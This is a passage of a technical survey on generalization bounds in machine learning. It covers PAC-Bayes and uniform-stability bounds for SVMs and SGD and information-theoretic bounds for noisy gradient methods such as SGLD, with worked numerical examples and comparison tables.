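Suppose n = 1,000, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, so that the guarantee has 90% confidence. For λ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.011, and the logarithmic term makes up nine tenths of it. If the noisy classifier has a training error of 0.1, its population error is then at most 0.15. For λ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.109, and the same training error gives a population error of at most 0.29. The stability term grows as 1/λ², so the bound loosens quickly as the penalty weakens.

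The number of dimensions does not appear in the bound, although Gaussian noise in infinitely many dimensions has infinite length. The noise affects a prediction only through its inner product with φ(x), which is a Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ‖φ(x)‖. The noisy classifier's error on each training example is therefore exactly the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds y⟨w, φ(x)⟩/(σ‖φ(x)‖).

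That probability also explains why σ cannot simply be large. Suppose that λ = 0.1, every φ(x) has length 1 and every training example has y⟨w, φ(x)⟩ = 1, so the SVM itself makes no training errors:

| σ | Training error of the noisy classifier | Right-hand side | Limit on its population error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.011 | 0.217 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.057 |
| 0.3 | 0.0004 | 0.021 | 0.023 |
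| 0.1 | 0 | 0.109 | 0.103 |

Each row holds for a value of σ fixed in advance. If we choose σ after seeing the results, we have to correct for the choice. Rivasplata and colleagues divide δ by τ(τ + 1), where τ is the number of values their optimizer tries. For τ = 20 this adds about 6 nats to the numerator of the logarithmic term.

### Experiments with PIM and RIN

Rivasplata and colleagues compared four bounds for SVMs on standard classification datasets. They report results for the smallest dataset, PIM (768 examples with 8 features), and the largest, RIN (7,200 examples with 20 features). They trained on 80% of each dataset and tried a 7 × 7 grid of penalties and kernel widths. The kernel width determines how quickly the similarity of two inputs falls with distance. The penalty is C = 1/(λn), so a small C means strong regularization and a stable algorithm.

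Two of the bounds were classical stability bounds for the SVM without noise, one published by Bousquet and Elisseeff in 2002 and the other by Liu, Lugosi, Neu and Tao in 2017. Both gave trivial values almost everywhere on the grid. Each adds stability terms to the training hinge loss. When C is small, the weights and scores are also small, so the hinge loss is close to 1 even for examples that the SVM classifies correctly. When C is large, the stability terms are too large. With n = 1,000, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the 2002 bound adds 1.6 to the hinge loss, and the 2017 bound, which holds with 90% confidence, adds 0.26.

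The other two were PAC-Bayes bounds for the noisy classifier, one with the prior centred at the expected output and one with it centred at the origin. For the origin prior, the KL divergence is ‖W‖²/(2σ²), where W is the trained weight vector. On PIM, the expected-output prior gave the better bound almost everywhere for C below 0.5. On RIN, it was better only for small C and some kernel widths. For larger C it became loose, while the origin bound hardly changed. When Rivasplata and colleagues used the bounds to choose the penalty and kernel width on RIN, the expected-output bound appeared to lead to better values, with a test error of about 0.12 for the noisy classifier, much lower than with the origin bound.

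They describe their bound as apparently the first based on stability to give nontrivial values. The evidence is fairly thin because the published plots come from a single random split of each dataset, although the qualitative results did not depend on the split. The origin bound also has the practical advantage that its noise level σ can be tuned without adding a penalty to the bound. Dividing a linear classifier's weights by σ does not change its predictions, and after this rescaling the prior is N(0, I) for every σ. The expected-output prior instead becomes N(E A(S)/σ, I), which depends on σ.

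Strong regularization favours a prior centred at the expected output over one centred at the origin. The SVM's objective is 1 at w = 0, so at the minimum (λ/2)‖W‖² ≤ 1, and the KL divergence from the origin prior is at most 1/(λσ²). For n = 1,000, σ = 1 and λ = 0.1, this limit is 10 nats, compared with 1 nat for the expected-output prior. For λ = 0.01, the limits are 100 and 99 nats. The expected-output prior has the better worst-case guarantee when λn is above about 10. However, the origin bound uses the actual ‖W‖, which may be well below its limit, whereas the stability bound always uses the worst case.

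### Where to centre the prior

When the prior and posterior are Gaussians with the same covariance σ²I, choosing a prior means choosing a centre c, and the KL divergence is ‖A(S) − c‖²/(2σ²). For every fixed c,

E‖A(S) − c‖² = E‖A(S) − E A(S)‖² + ‖E A(S) − c‖²,

so the expected output is the best fixed centre on average, and any other costs its squared distance from the expected output. What matters in practice is how much of the distance the user can compute or bound.

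| Centre | Distance in the KL term | How the user gets it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | ‖A(S)‖ | Measures it | Large when the weights are large |
| Initial weights w₀ | ‖A(S) − w₀‖ | Measures it | Grows as training moves the weights |
| Expected output | ‖A(S) − E A(S)‖ | Bounds it through β | Needs a proven stability constant |
| Output on k of the n examples | ‖A(S) − A(S_k)‖ | Measures it | Only n − k examples count in the bound |

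The prior can be centred on the initial weights because the user draws them before looking at the data. The starting point does not affect the SVM's solution, but it can matter greatly for neural networks. Suppose that a network's initial weights have length 30 and training moves them by 3. With σ = 0.03, the KL divergence is about 500,000 nats if the prior is centred at the origin and 5,000 nats, 100 times smaller, if it is centred at the initial weights. Even the smaller value requires many thousands of examples for a useful bound.

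In the last row, S_k is a part of the sample reserved for choosing the prior. Consider an algorithm that averages its examples, each with variance v around the mean. The expected squared distance from its output to its expected output is v/n, and to the average of the first k examples it is v(1/k − 1/n). With half the sample reserved, the second quantity is also v/n, so the KL divergence is the same on average, but the bound divides by n/2 instead of n. For n = 1,000 and a KL divergence of 1 nat, reserving half the sample raises the right-hand side of the Langford–Seeger bound from about 0.011 to 0.020. In return, the user can measure the distance and needs no stability constant. If the stability bound on the KL divergence is 99 nats but the measured divergence is only 5, the right-hand side is 0.028 with reserved data and 0.109 with the stability bound.

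### Distributions over the random choices made in training

Many training methods are already random, so a PAC-Bayes analysis can use that randomness instead of adding noise to the weights. London (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Randomized Learning with Application to Stochastic Gradient Descent*, applies this idea to *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which trains a model in T small steps. Each step picks a training example at random and moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most reduces the loss on that example. Once we fix the sequence of picks θ = (i_1, ..., i_T), the rest of the run is deterministic, so we can write the hypothesis as A(S, θ). London's prior P and posterior Q are distributions over θ. The natural prior is uniform sampling, and Q can be any other sampling scheme, including one that uses the data to favour difficult examples.

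Here the prior is fully known, and the KL divergence is zero if the user keeps to uniform sampling. The earlier PAC-Bayes proof fixed a hypothesis and averaged over samples, which made the training loss an average of independent terms. If we fix θ instead, the hypothesis A(S, θ) still changes with the sample, so the terms are no longer independent, and we need stability to control their dependence.

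London uses two stability constants. The first, γ, is the most that the loss at any point can change when one training example changes, after averaging over θ drawn from P. The second, γ_Θ, is the most it can change when one of the T picks changes. For a loss in [0, M] and a prior that makes its T picks independently, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every Q satisfies

E_Q[F − F_S] ≤ γ + √(2 (KL(Q‖P) + log(2/δ)) ((M + 2nγ)²/n + 4Tγ_Θ²)).

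To get the usual 1/√n rate, we need γ of order 1/n and γ_Θ of order 1/√(nT). London proves that SGD satisfies both conditions if the training objective is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least some κ > 0 in every direction). With suitable step sizes, γ ≤ 2L²/(κn) and γ_Θ ≤ 2L²/(κT). For M = L = κ = 1, n = T = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and uniform sampling, the bound on the gap is 0.17. With κ = 0.1, it is about 1.6, which is vacuous.

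A posterior that depends on the data can make the bound much looser, because the KL divergence adds up over the steps. Suppose SGD draws from a favoured half of the examples with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5 throughout training. The divergence is only 0.02 nats per step, but it reaches 201 nats over 10,000 steps and raises the bound in the example from 0.17 to 1.3.

London designed an adaptive sampler with this penalty in mind. It raises an example's sampling weight when the model does badly on it and lets old adjustments fade. London tested it on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small photographs in 10 classes. Adaptive sampling reduced the training loss faster than uniform sampling, and with one of the two update rules it gave modest but consistent gains in test accuracy early in training. More aggressive adjustment reduced the training loss faster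 still but lowered test accuracy, as the KL term would suggest. However, the theorem above does not apply to this network, because its objective is not convex and, as London notes, nobody had shown that γ_Θ is small enough without strong convexity.

For such cases London has another theorem that needs no γ_Θ and only an average form of data stability. It replaces the KL divergence with the χ² divergence and gives

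E_Q[F − F_S] ≤ √((χ²(Q‖P) + 1)(2M²/n + 12Mγ)/δ).

Because this bound divides by δ, it loosens quickly as δ shrinks. With uniform sampling, n = 10,000, M = 1 and γ = 0.0002, it is 0.23 at δ = 0.05 and 0.51 at δ = 0.01, while the first theorem gives 0.17 and 0.21 in the strongly convex example. London also proves a single-draw version of the first theorem. This version requires Q to make its T picks independently and adds a term γ_Θ√(2T log(2/δ)).

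### A faster rate, with a larger price for the KL divergence

The product nγ seriously limits London's first theorem when γ is of order 1/√n, which is typical for SGD on convex problems without strong convexity. In that case nγ/√n is of order 1, so the bound does not shrink as n grows. Zhou, Lei and Kabán (2023) removed this limitation in *Toward Better PAC-Bayes Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* by using a sharper inequality for stable algorithms, which the next subsection describes.

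They let the stability constant depend on θ. For each fixed θ, the algorithm has loss stability γ_θ. For smooth convex losses and a small enough constant step size η, they show that γ_θ is at most 2L²η times the number of picks of the most frequently picked example. When SGD makes 10,000 uniform picks from 10,000 examples, that example typically appears six or seven times, although the average is one. Zhou and colleagues therefore assume that γ_θ rarely exceeds its average under the prior by much. Formally, for some constant c and every δ' up to 1/n,

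γ_θ ≤ E_P γ_θ + c log(1/δ') with probability at least 1 − δ' over θ drawn from P.

If c is at most of the order of E_P γ_θ, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every Q satisfies, up to a constant factor,

E_Q[F − F_S] ≲ (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)) max{E_P γ_θ log² n, M/√n}.

This theorem does not need γ_Θ. Zhou and colleagues verify the assumption for SGD on convex losses, smooth or not, and for randomized coordinate descent, which updates one randomly chosen weight at a time. For smooth losses with T of order n and η of order 1/√T, the bound shrinks like 1/√n up to logarithmic factors. London's theorem for the strongly convex case gives a vacuous bound when κ is of order 1/√n, a common choice for regularization. *Randomized Pairwise Learning with Adaptive Sampling* (2025) proves a bound of the same form for losses that depend on pairs of examples, as in ranking.

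The newer bound improves on London's by a factor of up to √n, but the KL divergence now appears outside the square root. Let K = KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ) and M = 1, and ignore constants, logarithms of n and the γ_Θ term. For stability constants γ between 1/n and 1/√n, London's bound is about √K √n γ and the newer one is about K/√n, so the newer bound is smaller when K < (nγ)². At γ = 1/√n this means K < n, so the newer bound is smaller whenever either bound is useful. At γ = 1/n it means K < 1, so London's bound is usually better for very stable algorithms. Zhou and colleagues say London's bound is better only when the KL divergence is of order n, which they call unlikely. Neither bound is useful in that case, since London's contains a term of order M√(K/n). The advantage of London's bound at γ = 1/n is more relevant in practice.

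The new rate also gives little information about numerical values. At n = 10,000 the factor log² n is 85. If the most frequently picked example appears six or seven times, L = 1 and η = 0.01, then E_P γ_θ is about 0.13, and its product with log² n is about 11 before the unspecified constant. The bound on the gap averaged over samples is better because it replaces London's term 12M E_P γ with 16 E_P γ_θ², which is much smaller when γ_θ is small. With M = 1, n = 10,000, E_P γ_θ = 0.01, E_P γ_θ² = 0.0001 and uniform sampling, it gives 0.042, compared with 0.35 from London's version.

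Zhou and colleagues leave open whether a prior on the weights or a prior on the training choices gives better bounds. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights requires argument stability, and the user must tolerate noisy predictions. A prior on the training choices θ leaves the trained model unchanged and requires only loss stability, but it gives no more information than a bound for a fixed randomized algorithm unless the user adapts the sampling to the data.

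### The best rates for deterministic algorithms

If the algorithm is deterministic, or θ is fixed in advance, the KL divergence is zero. How good such bounds can be then depends on how large the generalization gap of an algorithm with loss stability γ can be at confidence 1 − δ, a question that took from 2002 to 2026 to answer.

Bousquet and Elisseeff applied McDiarmid's inequality directly to the gap. Replacing one example changes the population loss by at most γ and the training loss by at most γ + M/n, so the gap changes by at most 2γ + M/n. Its mean is at most γ, and therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ,

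F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S)) ≤ γ + (2nγ + M)√(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

The stability term is now of order √n γ, although the expected gap is at most γ. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) gives the ordinary example of minimizing a convex training loss plus a strongly convex penalty, where γ is of order 1/√n and the 2002 bound does not shrink as n grows.

Feldman and Vondrak reduced the stability term twice, in 2018 and 2019. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, simplified the argument and explained where the factor of √n came from. They write n times the gap, up to an error of 2γn, as a sum of n terms, one for each example. Beyond the part that depends on its own example, each term fluctuates by up to order √n γ as the other examples vary. Two different terms have a covariance of at most 4γ², so these fluctuations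 largely cancel, but the 2002 bound is no better than it would be if they were all identical. To use the cancellation at high confidence, Bousquet and colleagues group the examples into blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on, and bound the contribution of each block size separately. There are about log₂ n block sizes, so the result contains a factor of log n. They asked whether this factor could be removed.

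Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026) remove the logarithmic factor in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. They first take each example to be a random sign and bound an exponential average of the sum by the expected number of fixed points of a random map on sign vectors. This number does not grow with n. They then extend the result to arbitrary examples by pairing each example with an independent copy and using random signs to choose between them. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) obtains the same rate.

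| Source | Stability term, up to constants | Its size in n when γ = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | √n γ √log(1/δ) | Does not shrink |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | √(γM log(1/δ)) | n^(−1/4) |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2019 | γ log n log(n/δ) | log² n/√n |
| Bousquet and colleagues | γ log n log(1/δ) | log n/√n |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | γ log(1/δ) | 1/√n |

Every bound in the table also has a term of order M√(log(1/δ)/n), which comes from ordinary sampling error.

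The bound in the last row cannot be improved in general. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, constructed an algorithm with loss stability γ whose gap is at least γ/4 + M/(32√n) with probability at least 3/64. The examples are vectors along so many different axes that a sample rarely contains the same axis twice. The algorithm shifts its output slightly towards each vector in the sample, which lowers its training loss by about γ but doesn't lower its loss on new vectors. Half of the axes carry vectors twice as long as the others, with twice the loss, and the M/√n term comes from samples that happen to contain too many short vectors.

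This result leaves open how the gap behaves at high confidence. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, answered this with a single learning problem where, for all p from 1 up to a constant fraction of n, the gap is at least a constant times min{M, γp + M√(p/n)} with probability at least e^(−p). With p = log(1/δ), this lower bound matches the upper bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, so the linear dependence on log(1/δ) is unavoidable in any bound that covers all loss-stable algorithms.

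Better rates need further assumptions. *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD* (2026) reports that in 2021 Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy obtained a rate of 1/n for the excess loss over the best hypothesis under a Bernstein condition, which bounds the variance of this excess loss by a multiple of its mean.

The PAC-Bayes bound of Rivasplata and colleagues has a stability term proportional to √log(1/δ). This is better than Dewasurendra's lower bound allows for algorithms with stable losses, because the PAC-Bayes bound assumes that the hypothesis itself moves little in Hilbert norm. The bound of Zhou and colleagues has two extra factors of log n. One comes from the inequality of Bousquet and colleagues, so the 2026 improvement should remove it. The other comes from allowing γ_θ to exceed its average, so it would remain.

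A better rate does not guarantee a better number, even here. With explicit constants, the bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen is

e[33γ log(e²/δ) + M√(2 log(e²/δ)/n)].

For M = 1, δ = 0.05, n = 10,000 and γ = 1/n, the new bound is 0.13, while the 2002 bound is 0.037. At n = 1,000,000 and γ = 1/√n = 0.001, the new bound is 0.46 and the 2002 bound is 2.4.

### From the noisy predictor to the deterministic one

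Most users want a single classifier that always gives the same prediction for the same input. For a linear classifier w, a bound on the error of the noisy version also gives a bound on the error of w. If w misclassifies an example, then y⟨w, φ(x)⟩ is zero or negative, and adding symmetric noise to w leaves it zero or negative with probability at least ½. The error of w is therefore at most twice the average error of its noisy version. For the SVM with λ = 0.1 and a noisy training error of 0.1, the bound of 0.15 on the noisy classifier's error gives a bound of 0.30 on the SVM's error.

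The scores of a neural network are not linear in its weights, so noise can push them systematically in one direction. The usual argument therefore relies on *margins*. The margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and the classifier errs when the margin is zero or negative. Let F^ρ(w) be the probability that the margin on a fresh example is at most ρ, and let F_S^ρ(w) be the fraction of training examples with margin at most ρ. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the condition that, with probability at least ½, the noise u moves every score by less than ρ/4 on every possible input. The argument then has four steps.

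1. Keep only the draws of u that satisfy the condition. For these, every margin moves by less than ρ/2.
2. If the original network errs on an example, its margin is at most 0, so the noisy network's margin is below ρ/2. Hence F⁰(w) ≤ F^(ρ/2)(w + u).
3. If the noisy network has a margin of at most ρ/2 on a training example, the original has a margin of at most ρ. Hence F_S^(ρ/2)(w + u) ≤ F_S^ρ(w).
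4. A PAC-Bayes bound for the loss at margin ρ/2 connects the right-hand side of step 2 to the left-hand side of step 3. Discarding at most half of the noise distribution raises the KL divergence to at most 2 KL(Q‖P) + 2 log 2.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, this gives

F⁰(w) ≤ F_S^ρ(w) + 4√((KL(Q‖P) + log(6n/δ))/(n − 1)),

where Q is the distribution of w + u. Neither side contains noise any more. The residual terms of the last section are gone, and in their place the user counts every training example with a margin below ρ as an error. The constant 4 makes the formula demanding. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, adding no more than 0.1 to the training term requires a KL divergence of at most about 16 nats.

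The noise should therefore be as large as the condition allows. In 2018, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro used noise of equal size in every direction, with the prior at the origin, and bounded the change in the scores by a product of the layers' norms. Yi and colleagues keep this prior but allow a covariance σ²R that differs between directions. They describe the network by a sensitivity matrix B, chosen so that no score moves by more than ‖Bu‖. Minimizing an upper bound on the KL divergence then gives

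R = (I + (16κ‖w‖²/ρ²) BᵀB)⁻¹, with κ ≈ 4.05.

For ‖w‖ = 10 and ρ = 1, a direction with sensitivity 0.1 gets relative variance 0.015, while one with sensitivity 0.001 keeps 0.99.

How much this helps depends on B. For a network with l layers of width h and K output classes, the 2018 bound has a factor of h log(lh) under the square root. If B treats all directions within a layer alike, the corresponding factor in the new framework is h², which is worse for wide networks, as Yi and colleagues acknowledge. If the scores depend on only K directions in each layer, the factor is K. For h = 1,000, l = 10 and K = 10, the three factors are about 9,200, 1,000,000 and 10. The factor of K is valid only if the network has that structure on every input, and Yi and colleagues say other networks must use the looser form.

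The margin formula holds for any prior that does not depend on the sample, so we could also centre the prior at the expected output and bound the KL divergence by stability. Rivasplata and colleagues proposed finding the argument stability of networks trained by SGD as future work, but even a good constant would not be enough. For example, suppose that φ(x) can be any unit vector in 100 dimensions for the SVM with n = 1,000 and λ = 0.1. The condition must hold for all inputs at once, so it depends on the full length of the noise, about σ√100, and σ must fall to 0.025 when ρ = 1. The bound on the KL divergence then rises from 1 nat to about 1,600, and the formula adds about 5 to the training term. The factor-of-two argument gave 0.30 for the same classifier because it applies to one input at a time.

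## Noise at every step of gradient training

The noisy networks of the last section receive all their noise after training. *Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011 as a way of sampling from Bayesian posteriors, adds a little noise to every training step instead:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η g(W_{t−1}, B_t) + ξ_t.

B_t is the training example, or small batch of examples, that the algorithm picks at step t. The gradient g(w, B_t) points in the direction where the loss on B_t rises fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction. η is the step size, and ξ_t is fresh Gaussian noise with variance ρ² in each coordinate. Without the noise, the algorithm is ordinary SGD.

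### Adding up information over the steps

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, bound the mutual information between the output of such an algorithm and its training sample. They assume that no gradient has norm greater than L and that the rule for picking examples does not depend on the weights, but they do not assume that the loss is convex.

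1. *Data processing.* The output W is the last point of the path W_1, ..., W_T, so it carries no more information about S than the whole path does. The sample affects the path only through the picked examples, so I(W;S) is at most the information between the path and B_1, ..., B_T.
2. *Chain rule.* That information is a sum over steps. The term for step t is the information that W_t adds about the picks once we know the earlier weights. Given W_{t−1}, the new weights depend only on B_t and fresh noise, so the term is at most I(W_t;B_t|W_{t−1}).
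3. *One step.* Given W_{t−1} = w and the pick, W_t has distribution N(w − ηg, ρ²I). Any reference distribution that does not depend on the pick gives an upper bound on the information, so take N(w, ρ²I). By the Gaussian identity, the divergence is η²‖g‖²/(2ρ²), which is at most η²L²/(2ρ²).

In total, I(W;S) ≤ Tη²L²/(2ρ²), so the Xu–Raginsky bound gives an expected gap of at most (RLη/ρ)√(T/n). For the third step, Pensia and colleagues use a slightly better bound, (d/2) log(1 + η²L²/(dρ²)), which is nearly the same when d is large.

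For n = 10,000, a loss in [0,1], L = 1, η = 0.005, ρ = 0.1 and T = 40,000 (four passes over the data), each step adds at most 0.00125 nats of mutual information. The whole run adds at most 50 nats, so the expected generalization gap is at most 0.05.

The noise in this example is very large, though. With small steps and enough time, SGLD samples approximately from a Gibbs posterior with inverse temperature τ = 2η/ρ². Here τ = 1, so weights with a training loss of 0 are only 2.7 times as likely as weights with a training loss of 1, and the algorithm learns almost nothing. Reducing ρ to 0.01 raises τ to 100, but it also raises the information bound to 5,000 nats and increases the bound on the generalization gap to 0.5.

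For a fixed number of passes, T grows in proportion to n, so the sample size cancels from the bound. Pensia and colleagues get a bound that shrinks as n grows by using step sizes η_t = c/t with noise variance η_t. The gap is then at most RL√(c(log T + 1)/n), which is 0.018 for c = 1 and ten passes over the 10,000 examples.

The proof covers any function of the path, including the average of the iterates, and it allows sampling without replacement. It doesn't cover samplers that depend on the current model, such as London's. The same argument applies to momentum methods, which also carry a velocity from step to step, if noise is added to both the velocity and the weights, but the information bound doubles.

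Gaussian noise is again a good choice. For noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius η, Pensia and colleagues get a bound of d log(1 + L) nats per step, which is 69 nats for L = 1 and d = 100. For Gaussian noise of about the same length, the bound is 35 nats.

### Comparing two neighbouring runs

The reference distribution in step 3 stays at the old weights, so the bound counts the whole gradient as information about the sample, although most of the gradient would be the same if we replaced one example. If each step uses the average gradient over all n examples, the averages on two neighbouring samples differ by at most 2L/n at the same weights. The Gaussian identity and the chain rule then limit the KL divergence between the two output distributions to 2Tη²L²/(n²ρ²). For a loss in [0,1], Pinsker's inequality limits the expected gap to ηL√T/(ρn), which is 0.001 in the example, 50 times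 smaller than before. By the chain of implications for distributional stability, the same calculation gives I(W;S) ≤ 0.02 nats instead of 50, so the earlier bound was weak because of the choice of reference, not because of mutual information itself.

If each step uses a single example, the two runs take the same step unless the algorithm picks the replaced example, which happens with probability 1/n. Averaging the divergences of the two cases gives a bound of only ηL√T/(ρ√n), or 0.1. But the new weights do not reveal which example the algorithm picked. Their distributions in the two runs are the mixtures (1 − 1/n)A + D/n and (1 − 1/n)A + D'/n, where A comes from the shared examples and D and D' from the replaced one. The KL divergence between the mixtures is at most about

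(1/n²) ∫ (D − D')²/A,

so the bound on the gap shrinks like 1/n again. The catch is that A must overlap with D and D'. The integral can grow like exp(4η²L²/ρ²), so the noise in each coordinate has to be at least comparable to the length of a gradient step.

Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, were the first to get the 1/n rate for SGLD, using a differential equation for how the density of the weights changes. For a loss in [0,1], their bound on the expected gap is

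(2k₀ + Δ√(τ Σ_t η_t))/n,

where Δ is the largest difference between the gradients of two examples at the same weights. The sum covers the steps after step k₀, when the step size has fallen far enough that ητΔ² ≤ log 2, which means that ηΔ is at most about 0.59ρ. In the example Δ is at most 2, no step is too large, and the bound is 0.0028. With ρ = 0.01 every step is too large, and the bound is 2T/n = 8.

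Noise also helps stability when the loss is not convex. If a loss surface has two valleys separated by a ridge, and plain gradient descent passes close to the ridge, replacing one training example can send the run into the other valley, far from the original run. To control this for SGD on non-convex losses, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) needed step sizes that shrink like 1/t. With smooth noise, both runs enter each valley with nearly the same probability. Applying the same update to two distributions never increases the KL divergence between them, although it can greatly increase the distance between two points.

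### Replacing the worst-case gradient

For deep networks, the largest possible gradient may be far longer than the gradients that occur in training. In *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning*, Li, Luo and Qiao (2019) replace L using a method they call *Bayes-stability*. Let Q_z be the output distribution when one training example is z, averaged over the other examples. For a loss in [0,1] and any prior P that does not depend on the sample, the expected gap is at most 2 E_z √(2 KL(Q_z‖P)). If P is the average output distribution, the expected divergence equals I(W;Z_i), so the bound is close to the single-example bound of Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, with a constant four times as large.

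For SGLD, Li and colleagues choose a prior in which a blank example with zero gradient takes the place of z. A full-gradient step with z then differs from one without it by (η/n) g(w, z), and the bound becomes

(2η/(ρn)) √(Σ_t G_t),

where G_t is the average squared length of the examples' gradients at step t. For small batches, the constant 2 becomes 5.7, and η must be at most ρ/(14L). In the example, this gives 0.0057 if every gradient has length 1 and 0.0011 if their typical length is 0.2.

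Li and colleagues tested the full-gradient version on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. They trained a small network on 10,000 images, with some of the labels replaced by random ones. More random labels increased both the generalization gap and the bound. The bound grew because the gradients stayed large for more of the training run. With the correct labels, the gradients shrank, so further training added little to the bound. The bound was still well above the measured gap.

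Li and colleagues used noise with ρ = 0.2η, which makes the bound (10/n)√(Σ_t G_t). The bound stayed below 1 on all 60,000 images, but they stopped at 90% training accuracy because full-gradient training was slow. At that noise level, the theorem for small batches would need gradient norms of at most about 0.014. They suggest clipping the gradients, or relaxing the step-size condition tenfold, which makes the constant in the bound about ten times larger. They also note that a network that perfectly fits random labels for ten classes has a generalization gap of 0.9, so a bound twice that size is useless because it exceeds 1.

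Banerjee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Exponential Family Langevin Dynamics*, use the differences between gradients instead of their sizes. Their per-step term contains the squared difference between the gradients of two batches that differ in one example, and they average over neighbouring samples instead of taking the worst pair. If all gradients in the example above have length 1 but differ by at most 0.1, replacing 2L by 0.1 lowers the full-gradient bound from 0.001 to 0.00005. They report that in their experiments these differences were orders of magnitude smaller than the gradients. Their bounds were below 1, tighter than those of Li and colleagues, and rose with the share of random labels.

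Their theorem also requires less noise. For Gaussian noise, ρ must be at least about 2.8 times ηΔ, where Δ is now the largest gradient difference among the actual examples at the current weights. The theorem covers other kinds of noise too. In noisy sign-SGD, for example, each weight moves up or down by a fixed amount, and the gradient determines only the probability of each direction. *Generalization Bounds for Gradient Methods via Discrete and Continuous Prior* (2022) gives PAC-Bayes bounds that hold with high probability and apply to some variants of gradient descent that are deterministic or have only discrete noise.

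| Bound for SGLD | Rate in n | Growth with the number of steps T | In place of the gradient bound L | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensia and colleagues | 1/√n | √T | Nothing | Average |
| Mou and colleagues, stability | 1/n | √T | Largest difference between two gradients | Average |
| Mou and colleagues, PAC-Bayes | 1/√n | Bounded with a penalty on the weights | Gradient lengths along the path | High probability |
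| Li and colleagues, Bayes-stability | 1/n | √T, less if gradients shrink | Gradient lengths along the path | Average |
| Li and colleagues, continuous time | 1/n | Bounded | Nothing | Average |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 1/n | √T, less if gradient differences shrink | Gradient differences along the path | Average |

The growth rates hold for a constant step size and noise level, and the rates in n hold for a fixed T. If the number of passes over the data is fixed instead, T grows in proportion to n, so a bound of √T/n shrinks only like 1/√n.

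Gradient lengths also seem informative outside classification. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) applies SGLD bounds to models that generate data by reversing a gradual noising process. In experiments on a simple mixture of Gaussians, it compares the measured gap with √(ητG/n), where G is the average squared gradient length. It finds that gradient lengths are a useful indicator of generalization, even for SGD and the optimizer Adam, where the theory does not strictly apply.

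### Bounds that do not grow with training time

A bound that grows like √T eventually becomes useless, even if the algorithm converged long before. It keeps growing because the chain rule adds the information the weights gain at every step without subtracting the part that later noise erases.

The PAC-Bayes bound of Mou and colleagues accounts for this erasure. They add a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss, which pulls the weights towards zero. Their prior is the distribution that the same noisy process would have with only this penalty and no data. The bound then multiplies the squared gradient length at each step by exp(−λs/2), where s is the sum of the later step sizes. In the running example with gradients of length 1, the gradients contribute about 0.07 to the bound without the penalty and 0.02 with λ = 0.1. With the penalty, their contribution never exceeds 0.02, however long training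 lasts.

Li and colleagues get a limit with the faster 1/n rate for continuous-time Langevin dynamics, the idealized process in which the steps become infinitely small. For a bounded loss in [0,1] with the same penalty, the expected gap at any time is at most

(2e^(4τ)L/n) √(τ/λ).

For λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this is 0.035 when τ = 1 and about 5 × 10¹⁴ when τ = 10. A different argument gives a limit of 8τ/n, which is only 0.0008 for τ = 1, but the bound approaches this limit over a time of order e^(4τ)/λ. That time is about 550 for τ = 1 and more than 10¹⁸ for τ = 10, whereas the step sizes in the running example add up to 200.

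For the discrete algorithm, Li and colleagues add a term of order η√T to account for the difference from the continuous process. At a fixed step size η, this term grows with the number of steps T, so the bound no longer approaches a finite limit.

Farghly and Rebeschini (2021), in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*, proved bounds for SGLD that do not grow with time, and Futami and Fujisawa (2024) improved them. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) instead bounds the generalization gap of the Gibbs posterior directly. An earlier analysis of this kind by Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017) worked only for τ < n, where the algorithm does not fit the sample closely. Combined with the 2017 convergence results, the 2025 bounds cover SGLD at every temperature.

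Another 2025 work, *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations*, gives a general method for bounding the generalization error of noisy algorithms whose steps occur at random times. For SGLD, its terms are the same size as those of Mou and colleagues, so it unifies the proofs but does not improve the bound.

### Ordinary SGD and the perturbed path

Most people train with plain SGD or a close relative, and adding enough noise for a good SGLD bound usually hurts the fit. Neu and colleagues therefore leave the algorithm alone and add the noise only in the proof. Alongside the real path W_t, they define a perturbed path that starts at the same point:

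W̃_t = W̃_{t−1} − η g(W_{t−1}, B_t) + ξ_t.

This resembles SGLD, except that the gradient is computed at the real weights, so the noise never affects training. The noise accumulates, and after T steps W̃_T equals W_T plus Gaussian noise of variance Tρ². This is the Gaussian surrogate from the earlier section on Gaussian noise, with σ² = Tρ². We add the noise step by step only so that we can use the chain rule.

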